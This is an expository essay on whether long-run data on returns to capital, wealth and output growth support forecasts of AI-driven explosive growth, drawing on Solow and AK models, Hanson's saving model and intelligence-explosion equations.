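# Do aggregate growth data support predictions of explosive growth based on returns to capital?

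## The argument from compounding returns

In debates about the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means growth of world output above 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, introduced this threshold. One of the simplest arguments for predicting such growth starts from compound interest. Capital earns a return, its owner can reinvest the return, and the larger stock earns more the next year. Adding machines that can think and work to the stock should speed up this cycle.

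The economic record gives this idea little obvious support. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for some 150 years, and Davidson found no sign that this growth was speeding up. Returns on capital have exceeded growth for most of that time, and explosive growth has not followed. Whether this counts against explosive growth in the future depends on which step of the argument failed and whether it would fail again.

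### Output, capital and returns

Output is the inflation-adjusted value of everything an economy produces in a year. The growth rate, g, is the percentage by which output rises each year. Capital means produced things that people use in production, such as computers, software, and the barber's chair and scissors that Philip Trammell mentions in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Wealth is the market value of everything people own, including land, minus their debts. It can jump when house or share prices rise, even if nobody builds anything that year.

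The return on capital, r, is what a unit of capital earns its owner in a year, after inflation and wear, as a share of its value. A machine worth £1,000 that brings in £160 a year after running costs, and loses £100 of its value through wear, has a return of 6 per cent. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Robin Hanson, 1998) defines it more abstractly, as the rate at which capital makes more capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) notes that in an economy where machines could do everything, the return would literally be the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

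Growth economists write the loop as dK/dt = sY − δK, where K is capital, dK/dt is the amount by which capital grows per year, Y is output, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. In the simpler case of a single fund with a 6 per cent return, the fund grows at 6 per cent if the owner reinvests the whole return and at 3 per cent if the owner spends half of it.

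### The argument, premise by premise

1. Capital earns a positive return.
2. Its owners can reinvest that return.
3. What one investor can do, the whole economy can do.
4. Machine intelligence is capital of this kind, with a higher return, or with a return that rises as the machines improve.
5. Therefore growth becomes explosive.

Long records of returns on shares, bonds and housing show that capital earns a positive return, which hardly anyone disputes. No one doubts that owners can reinvest that return. How much they do reinvest is a separate question, which has to be answered from the history of saving and total wealth.

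The argument has long been weak at the step from one investor to the whole economy. In the 1770s Richard Price calculated that a penny lent at 5 per cent compound interest at the birth of Christ would by then have grown to more than "a hundred and fifty millions of earths, all solid gold". At simple interest, where the lender never reinvests the interest, it would have grown to about seven shillings. Price meant this as practical advice on the national debt. Karl Marx, in *Capital Vol. III Part V* (1894), reports that Prime Minister William Pitt took it seriously when he designed his sinking fund, a reserve for paying off the debt.

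Marx complained that Price had treated capital as "a mere number that increases itself" and had forgotten the labour needed to make it yield anything. He quotes an earlier writer, Thomas Hodgskin, who said of the demands of compound interest that "constantly the productive power of labour refuses to satisfy them". Price had also assumed that the rate of profit stays constant as capital accumulates, whereas Marx thought that it falls. This assumption is the right one to challenge, even if one rejects Marx's own theory of profit.

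Trammell gives the modern version. A third hammer is less useful than the first two as long as people have only two hands. A saver who adds to the stock of capital therefore raises her own income but slightly lowers what every other owner earns per unit. Similarly, one owner of a desert oasis can profit by digging another, but if all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, they will have far more water to sell and earn less from it in total. A single investor can rightly treat the return on capital as fixed, but investment across the whole economy pushes it down. The relevant evidence for premise 3 is therefore how fast returns fall as capital accumulates and how income is divided between capital owners and workers.

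Premise 4 is meant to get around diminishing returns to capital. If machines can do the work of people as well as that of tools, the next machine need not be less useful than the last, and Trammell expects that the old correction would then no longer hold. The relevant evidence concerns how easily capital replaces labour, what growth models imply when it replaces labour entirely, and whether AI research shows signs of accelerating itself.

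Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs careful interpretation. At a return of 6 per cent, premises 1 to 3 imply growth of at most 6 per cent, far below Davidson's threshold. The case for explosive growth therefore depends on the phrase "a higher return, or with a return that rises", which covers two possibilities with very different consequences.

### Faster, accelerating and infinite growth

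Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. It follows the equation dX/dt = kX, where k is the rate, and the solution is X(t) = X₀e^(kt), where X₀ is the starting amount. At 6 per cent, a stock doubles about every 12 years indefinitely. Raising k to 12 per cent cuts the doubling time to about six years, but the doubling time remains constant. A machine economy that earned a 40 per cent return and reinvested all of it would meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth, but its growth would still be exponential.

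Growth accelerates when its percentage rate rises. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show how this could happen once machines do every task. Output is then Y = AK, where K is capital and A is output per unit of capital. If technology raises A at rate g and people invest a share s of output, then output grows at g + sA, ignoring depreciation. If A starts at 0.3, s is 20 per cent and g is 2 per cent a year, growth begins at 8 per cent a year. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 14 per cent; after 70 years it is 26 per cent. The rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a "Type I" growth explosion.

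Their "Type II" explosion is infinite output at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. It requires a stock whose rate of increase rises more than proportionally with its size, as in dX/dt = kX^p with p above 1. For example, if dX/dt = 0.06 X^1.5 and X starts at 1, the initial growth rate is 6 per cent, as with ordinary compounding at 6 per cent. But the first doubling takes 9.8 years, the second 6.9 and the third 4.9. Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a little over 33 years. The solution is X(t) = 1/(1 − 0.03t)², whose denominator reaches zero at t = 33.3.

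A constant return, however high, cannot make the percentage growth rate accelerate or produce a singularity, because the rate is the same in year 1,000 as in year 1. People who argue that growth will become explosive because capital compounds have usually switched from the exponential equation to one of the others without giving a reason.

Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that economists tend to write self-improvement as X raised to a power, and in that family of equations every accelerating path ends in a singularity. With dX/dt = X log X, however, the growth rate rises forever but X never becomes infinite. An equation of the form dX/dt = f(X) produces a singularity if the integral of 1/f(X) from the starting value to infinity is finite. This integral adds up the time that each small increase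 in X takes.

The table compares constant growth at 6 per cent with a path of Ord's logarithmic kind and with the singular path above. All three start at 1 with a growth rate of 6 per cent.

| Year | Constant: dX/dt = 0.06X | Accelerating: dX/dt = 0.06X(1 + ln X) | Singular: dX/dt = 0.06X^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 156 | 100 |
| 33 | 7.2 | 514 | 10,000 |
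| 40 | 11 | about 22,500 | no value |

The path that never reaches infinity is ahead of the one that does for more than 30 years. An observer with three decades of good data who predicted that the steeper curve would reach infinity would have been wrong.

All these equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but real feedback takes time because someone has to build the factory or train the next model. Ord calls the time for one cycle of feedback the generation time, and proves that a singularity requires it to shrink towards zero fast enough. He illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they design. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes half a year, and so on, so chip speed reaches infinity at the end of year four.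 If there is any minimum time for a doubling, even a day, chip speed stays finite. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely.

Few people in this debate expect output to become infinite. In an earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek note that physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. They use the equations that produce a singularity to describe growth only until land or energy runs short. The disagreement is about whether growth would accelerate and how far it would get.

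### Tomasik's equations for intelligence

In one version of this argument, intelligence compounds. Brian Tomasik sets out this version with two equations, then criticises it, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay first drafted around 2014. Let I be the intelligence of AI systems. While humans build them, engineers of fixed ability add a fixed amount of intelligence each year, so dI/dt = c and I grows linearly. Once AI builds itself, it improves at a rate proportional to its intelligence, so dI/dt = kI and I grows exponentially, with I(t) = I₀e^(kt).

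The equation for self-building AI is the compound interest equation with intelligence in place of money. It gives exponential growth at a constant rate, so accepting it does not establish that the growth rate will rise, let alone that there will be a singularity. The growth can also be slow. Tomasik notes that the constants matter. For example, if engineers add one unit a year to a starting level of 1, while self-improvement compounds continuously at 6 per cent a year from the same level, the self-improving system is behind for the first 71 years.

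Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, to which Tomasik replies in the same essay, uses a more general equation. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort going into the problem) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of making progress on it). If the AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence and the difficulty stays fixed, this reduces to dI/dt = kI. For the proportional growth rate to rise, the difficulty has to fall as the system improves, or the effort has to grow faster than the intelligence. Whether either is likely is a separate dispute, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for powerful self-improvement and the philosopher David Thorstad against it.

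Tomasik's objection is that the world already contains systems of this sort. The world economy uses its output to enlarge itself, and chip-makers design new chips on computers full of old ones. Both have grown exponentially, and neither is "fooming", the slang of this debate for a sudden runaway. Why should AI that improves AI be the exception? He adds that improving something far less intelligent than oneself is usually easier than improving an equal, so AI progress ought if anything to have been faster while humans were doing the lifting. (That point was stronger in 2014 than it is now, since it depends on a wide gap between the engineers and their product.)

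The objection succeeds in showing that feedback does not by itself imply explosive growth. The economy is a self-feeding system with a k of about 0.03, and it has grown at a compound rate of about 3 per cent. The objection is weaker as a forecast about AI. The economy's feedback loop depends on human workers, and investors cannot order more workers as they can machines. If the shortage of workers has kept k small, we cannot use the comparison to predict how a loop without workers would behave.

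Tomasik concedes a similar point. He thinks the best case for a rapid takeoff rests on the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them. An AI of human ability that thought 10,000 times faster than a person might be worth 10,000 engineers, and with enough hardware it could copy itself many times. Progress that was slow relative to the machines' thinking speed could then look very fast in calendar time. He also cites Hanson's reply that faster minds may give a one-time jump in output without changing the later growth rate.

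The effect on growth depends on how much of the loop speeds up. If thinking gets faster but building, testing and shipping do not, Hanson's single jump is the natural result. If the whole process speeds up, the growth rate rises. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would grow at about 22 per cent if it ran ten times faster, and at more than 30 per cent if it ran fourteen times faster. Ord similarly argues that a tenfold speed-up in AI research would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

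### What aggregate data could settle

Records of returns and growth can test whether the premises held in the past. In their strongest form, the premises are that investment never lowers the return on capital and that owners reinvest all of that return. If both had held for 150 years at a return of 6 per cent, the capital stock would have grown more than 6,000-fold. At 3 per cent a year, it would have grown about 84-fold. The difference is too large to miss, so if the observed growth of capital is nearer the lower figure, at least one premise was false in its strongest form. Owners may have spent much of their return, or added capital may have earned less than the capital already in place. Either finding would show that a high rate of return does not by itself imply explosive growth.

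The length of the growth record does not show whether the premises must keep failing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) accepts that American growth has been stable at roughly 2 per cent for 150 years, but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise it. He expects the tasks that improve slowly to hold the acceleration back. Trammell and Korinek argue that as long as someone can build machines that do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying. They expect rapid growth to follow at some point "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent".

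Steady growth is no evidence for an explosion either. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) describes today's exponential trends as fully consistent with its model, in which a singularity comes later. But the trends are just as consistent with no singularity at all, so they give the model little support. Ord makes the more general point that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns measured over a finite period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. He would still count more-than-proportional returns as some evidence for an explosion and less-than-proportional returns as some evidence against one.

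A forecast therefore has to consider why growth has been steady as well as the trend itself. If growth has been steady because each extra machine needed a worker, the trend is good evidence about the future only as long as machines need workers. If it has been steady because new ideas get harder to find, replacing the workers may not be enough to change the trend.

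## Returns on capital and the growth of total wealth

*The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015* (Jordà, Knoll and colleagues, 2017) provided the first long and broad record of what wealth earns. It covers yearly returns on government bills, government bonds, shares and housing in 16 countries that are rich today. Its main addition was housing, which makes up about half of the capital stock. Earlier work had mostly tracked house prices and left out rents.

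Jordà and colleagues define a year's return as the change in an asset's price plus the income it pays, after inflation. The income is dividends for shares, and rent minus maintenance and other running costs for housing. Most owners live in their homes and pay no rent, so the figures include the rent a tenant would pay for a similar house. The researchers took a recent ratio of rents to house prices and extended it back to the nineteenth century using separate indices of rents and prices, then checked the results against old newspaper advertisements and national accounts. Starting from the lowest or highest available ratio changes the average housing return by a little under one percentage point. They included the war years and excluded only a few years of hyperinflation.

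| Asset, 1870–2015 | Average real return (% a year) | Compound real return (% a year) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bills | 1.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Government bonds | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| Shares | 6.9 | 4.7 | 21.8 |
| Housing | 7.1 | 6.6 | 9.9 |

An argument about reinvestment should use the compound return. If a portfolio rises 50 per cent one year and falls 50 per cent the next, its average return is zero, but its owner has lost a quarter of the money. Share prices swing so much that the difference is large. Over 145 years, a stake would grow about 15,000-fold at the average return of 6.9 per cent a year, but about 740-fold at the compound return of 4.7 per cent.

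Jordà and colleagues calculated the return on total wealth by weighting the four assets by how much of each a country held, and weighting the countries by their output. Wealth earned 6.0 per cent a year on average, while output grew by 3.0 per cent. The return exceeded growth in 13 of the 15 decades, all except the decades of the world wars. It also exceeded growth in all 16 countries, by 1.3 percentage points in Italy and 6.3 in Finland. Since 1980 the return has averaged 6.1 per cent, almost exactly its average since 1950, while growth has slowed to 2.5 per cent.

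The economist Thomas Piketty was right that the return on capital (r) exceeds the economy's growth rate (g). His book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* made "r > g" famous as an explanation of why inherited fortunes outgrow the economy. He calculated returns from national balance sheets at scattered dates, and yearly market prices for more countries show the same pattern.

### Risk, lost markets and rising prices

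The gap between the return on capital and growth depends on which return one uses. Bills and bonds together earned about 1.9 per cent, roughly a point less than growth. A saver who held only these and reinvested everything would have seen her share of the economy halve about every 65 years. Shares and housing together earned 7.2 per cent. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on these findings, warns that people use the label "r > g" for two different issues: whether a government can carry its debt, which depends on the safe rate, and what happens to private fortunes, which depends mainly on the risky rate.

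The return on risky assets also fits the argument from compounding better, because houses and businesses count toward a nation's total wealth, while a government bond is a claim on taxpayers and cancels out of the total. But the extra five percentage points of return came with a chance of ruin, which is left out when the average return is compounded for centuries.

Investors' losses are hard to measure because stock exchanges tend to close when shares are losing their value. Jordà and colleagues filled the gaps where they could with prices from other exchanges or from trading outside any exchange. Otherwise, they compared the prices of the same shares before and after the closure. Investors in Portuguese shares lost 91 per cent after inflation around the revolution of 1974, and investors in German shares lost 62 per cent during the First World War. The Portuguese figure understates the losses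 because it covers only companies that survived, while the total value of the Portuguese market fell by more than 98 per cent.

Such episodes are rare enough that they lower the average return across the 16 countries by only about 0.1 points a year, although they lower it by about a full point for Portugal and Germany. The choice of countries is a more serious worry. The sample excludes Russia and China, where revolutions wiped out private shareholders, and an investor in 1870 could not have known which countries would still have a stock market in 2015.

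A good part of the 6 per cent return was never available for reinvestment because it came from owner-occupied housing, the largest single form of wealth. House prices have risen by only about 1 per cent a year after inflation, so most of the return on housing is rent. Owner-occupiers receive that rent as shelter, which they consume by living in the house. They can offset this by saving more of their wages, but they cannot invest the shelter itself in a new machine.

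Rising asset prices add to wealth but not to capital. Jordà and colleagues attribute much of the high returns of recent decades, and much of the growth of wealth relative to income, to these price rises, which they say let measured wealth grow "without running into diminishing returns". Recent returns are therefore poor evidence of what an additional factory would earn. If investors pay more for the same stream of profits, the return looks high while prices keep rising, but the next buyer earns a lower return.

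The figures also leave out taxes and trading costs. Buying and selling a house costs about 7.7 per cent of its value, or 0.8 percentage points a year for someone who moves every ten years, and trading in shares has cost investors about a point a year. Property taxes reduce the return on housing by up to another point. Together, these costs and taxes reduce the return on wealth to between 4 and 5 per cent, before any tax on income or capital gains. This is still above the growth rate, but by much less than the headline return.

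### How fast wealth has grown

If wealth had grown at the 6 per cent it earned while income grew at 3 per cent, the ratio of wealth to income would have doubled every 24 years. The history of that ratio therefore directly tests whether the return compounded across the whole economy.

According to *Regional Wealth Inequality*, a chapter of the 2026 World Inequality Report, total wealth in France and the United Kingdom was worth more than seven years of national income in each country at the start of the twentieth century. The ratio of wealth to income collapsed during the two world wars and has since recovered part of the ground. If wealth had grown at 6 per cent a year and income at 3 per cent, a ratio of seven would have risen to about 124 over a century. China now has the highest ratio among the major economies, at about nine. Piketty and the economist Gabriel Zucman, who compiled much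 of the long-run data, describe the ratio's path in the rich countries as U-shaped.

The wars explain the bottom of the U, but they cannot explain why the ratio is not in the hundreds. Even if they had destroyed three-quarters of a country's wealth, more than most countries lost, a gap of 3 points would have restored the ratio in less than 50 years.

World wealth rose from just over four times world income in 1995 to more than six times in 2025, growing about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than income. Wealth grew by nearly 7 per cent a year in East Asia, about 4.3 per cent in North America and Oceania, and just over 3 per cent in Europe. Even East Asia's rate is not close to explosive growth, and some of the growth in wealth reflects higher prices for existing houses and shares.

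The ratio of wealth to income should also rise when growth slows. If a country saves a share s of its income each year and income grows at rate g, then without price changes the ratio settles at s/g. With saving of 15 per cent and growth of 3 per cent, it settles at 5. If growth falls to 1.5 per cent and the saving rate stays the same, the ratio rises towards 10 over several generations and levels off there. During the rise, wealth grows faster than income because income growth has slowed, but an observer could easily mistake this for the start of a runaway process.

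### Where the return goes

How can wealth earn 6 per cent for 150 years and grow at about half that rate? It is a matter of accounting. In a year, a country's wealth increases by the return on that wealth plus wages, minus everything that people and governments consume. Dividing by wealth gives its growth rate:

growth of wealth = r − (consumption − wages) / wealth

Suppose a country has an income of 100 and wealth of 500. At a return of 6 per cent, wealth brings in 30, and wages make up the other 70. If the country consumes 85, it consumes 15 more than it earns in wages. That 15 comes out of the return and equals 3 per cent of wealth. The remaining 15 of the return goes into new capital, so wealth grows at 6 − 3 = 3 per cent.

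If income in this example also grows by 3 per cent, then next year's income is 103, wealth is 515 and the ratio of wealth to income is still 5. The return can stay at twice the growth rate forever without wealth growing faster than income. The gap between r and g measures how much of the return people consume, regardless of who consumes it. Shareholders might live on their dividends while workers save nothing, or workers might save for retirement while pensioners run down what they own.

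The same arithmetic limits how much extra saving could raise the growth of wealth. If the country consumed only its wages, cutting consumption from 85 to 70, wealth would grow at 6 per cent. If it consumed nothing and invested all 100, wealth would grow at 20 per cent, still short of the 30 per cent that defines explosive growth. Reaching 30 per cent would therefore require more output from each unit of capital.

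These calculations also assume that the return holds at 6 per cent while capital outruns the number of workers, which diminishing returns make unlikely.

### Does capital pay out more than it takes in?

One can check the accounting without asset prices by looking at the cash flows between capital and its owners. In the example, owners receive 30 from capital and reinvest 15. If owners as a class reinvested everything, the two figures would be equal.

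Abel, Mankiw and colleagues (1989) made this comparison in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* to find out whether a country can have too much capital. If capital grows at the same rate as the economy, g, each unit requires new investment of g a year and adds r a year to output after depreciation. If g is larger than r, the last unit requires more investment than it adds to output, and everyone could consume more, now and in every later year, with less capital. Economists call such an economy dynamically inefficient.

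Comparing the return on capital (r) with the growth rate (g) gives opposite results depending on which return is used, because the safe rate has usually been below growth and the risky rate above it. Abel and colleagues avoided this choice by comparing capital income with investment. Capital income was higher in the United States and the other major economies they examined, so they concluded that these economies are dynamically efficient.

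Owners of capital in rich countries have received net income from it year after year and have spent that income. This is strong evidence against the assumption, in the argument from compounding returns, that owners reinvest all their returns. If they did, the net payout would be zero.

Other economists have questioned how much the test proves about efficiency. Bloise and Reichlin (2023) agree that a safe rate below growth does not show that a country has too much capital, but point out that the test is inconclusive when capital income exceeds investment in some years and falls short in others. Barbie, Hagedorn and Kaul, in *Assessing Aggregate Tests of Efficiency for Dynamic Economies*, object that the test relies on strong assumptions about the future. Using a different criterion, they still find that the United States does not accumulate too much capital. Economists also disagree about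 Japan, which invested very heavily in the decades after the war. These objections concern what the payments imply for welfare and do not challenge the payments themselves, which are what matter here.

### One fortune in a growing economy

A single investor's wealth can grow faster than total wealth. If a family owns one millionth of all wealth, earns 6 per cent a year and spends none of the return, while total wealth grows at 3 per cent a year, its share of the total grows by about 2.9 per cent a year. At those rates, the family would own everything after about 480 years.

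At that point the calculation is inconsistent, because the family's wealth is now the total and the two can no longer grow at different rates. Either total wealth now grows at 6 per cent or the family no longer earns 6 per cent on what it reinvests. The rule that worked when the family owned a millionth of the economy fails well before it owns all of it, because the family's saving is by then the whole country's saving.

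No family has come close to owning everything, and the most common reason is spending. If the family spends 2 per cent of its fortune each year, the fortune grows at 4 per cent, and owning everything takes about 1,430 years instead of 480. If it spends 3 per cent, its share stays at one millionth indefinitely. A tax that takes a third of the return has the same effect as spending 2 per cent. If the family pays the tax and also spends 2 per cent, its fortune grows at 2 per cent and its share shrinks.

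What remains of a fortune is also divided among children. Splitting it in two every 30 years lowers the growth of each heir's share by about 2.3 percentage points a year, which offsets most of the advantage of r over g. Division doesn't reduce the descendants' combined wealth, but there are eventually thousands of them, and they would all have to agree not to spend it.

Losses matter more over longer periods. A family that had all its wealth in Portuguese shares in 1974 would have needed more than 80 years to regain its former share of the economy, even if its returns had exceeded economic growth by 3 percentage points a year. The world wars had a similar effect on whole classes of owners. Before 1914, Europe's net foreign assets were worth over 70 per cent of its yearly output, and the World Inequality Report describes how war, revolution and decolonisation wiped out most of them.

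New firms also reduce old fortunes' share of total wealth. A significant part of each year's growth comes from small companies that expand very quickly and take customers from established ones. Trammell notes that such companies are usually private while they are growing fastest, so the gains go to founders, early employees and a few large investors. Someone who inherits a broad portfolio of shares instead owns the established companies that are losing customers.

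Some of these limits slow the growth of individual fortunes but not of total wealth. When a family divides its money or loses business to a start-up, the wealth moves to somebody else. Spending, destruction and falling returns do slow the growth of the total, as do taxes when the government consumes the proceeds. This distinction matters for forecasts about AI because a change that made dynasties permanent, for example by ending inheritance disputes and bad luck, would concentrate wealth without making the economy grow faster.

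Piketty argues that the wealth of the rich grows faster than other people's because they save more and earn higher returns. As evidence, he cites American university endowments, the largest of which earned the highest returns from 1980 to 2010. In many of the models that economists have built on this idea, a wider gap between the return on capital (r) and the economy's growth rate (g) raises the level at which wealth inequality settles, but does not make inequality rise forever. The gap also has no direct bearing on how fast total output grows.

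### Franklin's two hundred years

In 1789, the year before he died, Benjamin Franklin set up a test of compound interest by adding a passage to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent to young married craftsmen, who would repay it over ten years, and then lend it out again. Franklin calculated that each fund would hold £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, after which the fund would hold £4,061,000. Franklin's friend Richard Price had calculated that a penny at compound interest would grow into globes of solid gold, but Franklin's plan was far more careful because it set a modest rate, specified who could borrow and had a closing date.

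Franklin's Boston and Philadelphia trusts started with the same sum and the same instructions. When they ended in 1990, Boston's held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Franklin had forecast the equivalent of about $18 million each, at the exchange rate of his day. The main trouble was a shortage of borrowers. The apprenticeship system died out, fewer craftsmen applied for loans, and some who did failed to repay. Boston's managers placed much of the money with a life insurance company and did better than Philadelphia's, who went on making small loans for longer.

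Both funds grew much less than the American economy. The dollar value of American output grew about 30,000-fold over the same two centuries. Boston's fund grew roughly 1,100-fold in dollars, or about 4,500-fold if we multiply by four to undo the planned spending at the halfway point. Even if both funds had earned 5 per cent throughout and paid out nothing, they would have grown only about 17,000-fold.

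The two funds had no heirs to support and had to reinvest for a hundred years at a time, yet they grew more slowly than the economy. One reason is that they made loans, which earn closer to the safe return than the risky one. The other is that the United States grew unusually fast because its population increased more than sixtyfold, so a return of 5 per cent did not exceed growth.

The trusts are only two cases, and a fund that had bought shares or Manhattan land would have done far better. But nobody writing a will in 1790 could have picked the right investments for 1890, and lending to craftsmen, as Franklin chose to do, was sensible at the time. To compound for centuries, an investor has to keep finding new uses for a growing sum as old ones disappear. Anyone who projects a fixed rate of interest over that long assumes that such uses will always be found.

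### Hanson's model of saving and investment

The accounting shows that people consume about half of what wealth earns, but not why they do so or what would lead them to consume more or less. Robin Hanson's 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* offers an explanation based on supply and demand. Savers supply capital, investment projects create demand for it, and the return on capital is the price that balances the two.

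On the supply side, people prefer to consume now rather than later, and Hanson puts this impatience at about 3 per cent a year. People who expect to be richer in the future have a further reason to consume now, so they want a higher return when growth is faster. The return that savers require is

r = p + ag

where p is impatience, g is here the growth of consumption per person, and a measures aversion to risk, which Hanson sets at 1. With g at 2 per cent, savers require 5 per cent. On this view r exceeds growth per person because people are impatient, and the gap will last as long as the impatience does.

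On the demand side, Hanson separates what an investor earns from what society earns. If a firm develops a better machine and competitors copy it, the firm receives only part of the benefit. Hanson writes the private return as r = iA, where A is the total return to everyone and i is the fraction the investor keeps. He assumes i is one half, and admits that this is somewhat arbitrary. A private return of 5 per cent then corresponds to a social return of 10 per cent.

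Total growth is the share of capital that people devote to making more capital, s, multiplied by the social return. With population growth of 1.4 per cent a year, total growth in the 1990s was 3.4 per cent, so s was 34 per cent. (This is higher than any official saving rate because Hanson's capital includes skills and knowledge.) Putting the equations together gives the social return that projects must offer before people will save a given share:

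A = (p − an) / (i − as)

where n is population growth. As s approaches i/a, which is 50 per cent with these numbers, the denominator approaches zero and the required return shoots upwards.

| Share saved (s) | Social return required (A) | Total growth (sA) |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 47.5% | 64% | 30% |
| 49% | 160% | 78% |

The economy therefore has two modes. In the slow mode, which covers all of history so far, better technology mainly makes people save more, and the return on investment barely changes. In the fast mode, saving has nearly reached its limit, so further improvements in technology raise the return and speed up growth. Explosive growth requires a moderate increase in saving, from 34 to about 47 per cent, but a sixfold increase in the return.

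Moreover, this has to be the return on the worst project that anyone funds. Many investments already earn far more than the average, but Hanson argues that a technology offering many more of them need not speed up growth, because investors compete the high returns away. Nobody owns the right to be the first to build a new kind of car or colonise the moon. If a project would be very profitable in ten years, rivals start earlier and earlier to get ahead of one another, until the expected return is no better than elsewhere. Hanson gives the example of Microsoft, whose control of the PC operating system gave it many lucrative opportunities in the 1990s. Companies had earlier competed openly for that position, and they spent more on it because they could see how valuable it would be.

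A technology that makes a moderate number of projects much more productive may thus leave both growth and returns unchanged. To change them, it has to improve almost every kind of investment at once, so that even the least promising kind earns a high return. Hanson defines a singularity as growth per person far above the rate of impatience. His conditions for one are that investment on balance benefits people other than the investors, that saving comes close to the limit i/a, and that the marginal project at that level of saving earns an enormous return.

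In the same essay, Hanson used past growth rates to infer saving relative to its limit. He found that it had risen from 34 per cent of the limit in 1825 to 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995, and would reach 100 per cent around 2150 if the trend continued. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that the trend was based on three usable points, and that people might be saving more because plague and confiscation had become less likely. Hanson did not dispute that the extrapolation was "especially problematic", and was already working on a different model.

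The returns that Jordà and colleagues later measured are a further problem for the forecast. Hanson calculated r from growth using the supply equation, rather than observing it. His calculated r rises from 3.8 per cent in 1825 to 5.0 per cent in 1995, but the measured return on wealth shows no such rise since 1870. The equation also sets r equal to impatience plus growth, so apart from the effect of population, the gap between r and g should stay the same when growth changes. In the data, the gap tends to be wider when growth is slower. This is evidence against using the equation to predict how returns change from one period to the next, and stronger evidence against using it to date a singularity.

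The account of investment races does not depend on that equation, and it is the more useful part of the essay. It explains how an economy can have very high returns on some investments for decades while its growth rate hardly changes, and what a new technology would have to do differently. Bostrom thought that superintelligence combined with nanotechnology would be broad enough. Hanson agreed that both could have very wide uses, but doubted that the first breakthroughs in either field would lead quickly to the next.

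## Diminishing returns when capital is added

Economists can take the return on capital as given when they account for past wealth, but not when they forecast, because the return depends on how much capital each worker already has. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model makes that dependence explicit, and economists still start from it when they study the effects of more saving.

### The Solow model

The first of the model's two equations describes production:

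Y = K^a (AL)^(1−a)

L is the number of workers and A measures how productive technology makes each of them, so AL is the number of effective workers. The exponent a lies between zero and one. If firms pay for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output, a equals the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital. Economists usually set it at about a third. The two exponents sum to one because a second factory with a second workforce should produce as much as the first.

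If capital doubles while workers and technology stay the same, output rises by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 1.26. The marginal product of capital, which is the output added by one more unit, equals aY/K. Since Y rises by 26 per cent and K doubles, the marginal product falls to 1.26/2 = 0.63 times its old value, a drop of 37 per cent.

The return on capital falls proportionally much more once wear is subtracted. In an economy with output of 100 and capital of 300, where 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, one more unit of capital adds 11.1 per cent of its value to yearly output. The return after wear is therefore 6.1 per cent. It falls to 2.0 per cent after capital doubles once, and below zero after it doubles again, because an extra unit of capital then adds less to yearly output than it loses to wear.

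The model's other equation is the investment loop, dK/dt = sY − δK. Dividing it by K gives the growth rate of capital:

growth of K = s(Y/K) − δ

If capital grows faster than effective labour, output per unit of capital falls, and the growth of capital slows with it. This goes on until capital grows only as fast as effective labour, at rate n + x, where n is the growth of the workforce and x the growth of A. Setting the two rates equal gives the long-run ratio of capital to output, which is the earlier s/g with wear included:

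K/Y = s / (δ + n + x)

Output then also grows at n + x. The saving share s affects how much capital the economy ends up with, but not its long-run growth rate.

Suppose the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year, technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and people save 24 per cent of output. Capital settles at three times output, and the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. If people start saving 30 per cent, capital growth jumps to 5 per cent, but output growth rises only to 3.7 per cent because capital's exponent is a third. The extra growth then halves about every 13 years. Growth eventually returns to 3 per cent, with output 12 per cent higher than it would have been and the return on capital down from 6.1 to 3.9 per cent.

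Solow's model takes the growth of A as given. Trammell and Korinek suggest that technology has mostly gone into making workers more productive because capital accumulates along with output but labour does not, so labour is scarcer and improving it is more profitable. On this account, capital in the developed world has kept pace with technology, which has advanced by about 2 per cent a year, and reinvestment alone could not have sustained growth.

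### The AK model

Suppose instead that returns to capital do not diminish at all:

Y = AK

Here A is output per unit of capital, not the A of Solow's model. Growth is sA − δ, so raising the saving share s raises growth permanently. With A at one third and the same 5 per cent wear, saving 24 per cent of output gives growth of 3 per cent, as in the Solow example, and the two economies differ only when saving changes.

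| Share of output saved | Solow: growth at first | Solow: long-run growth | AK: growth at all dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 3.0% | 28.3% |

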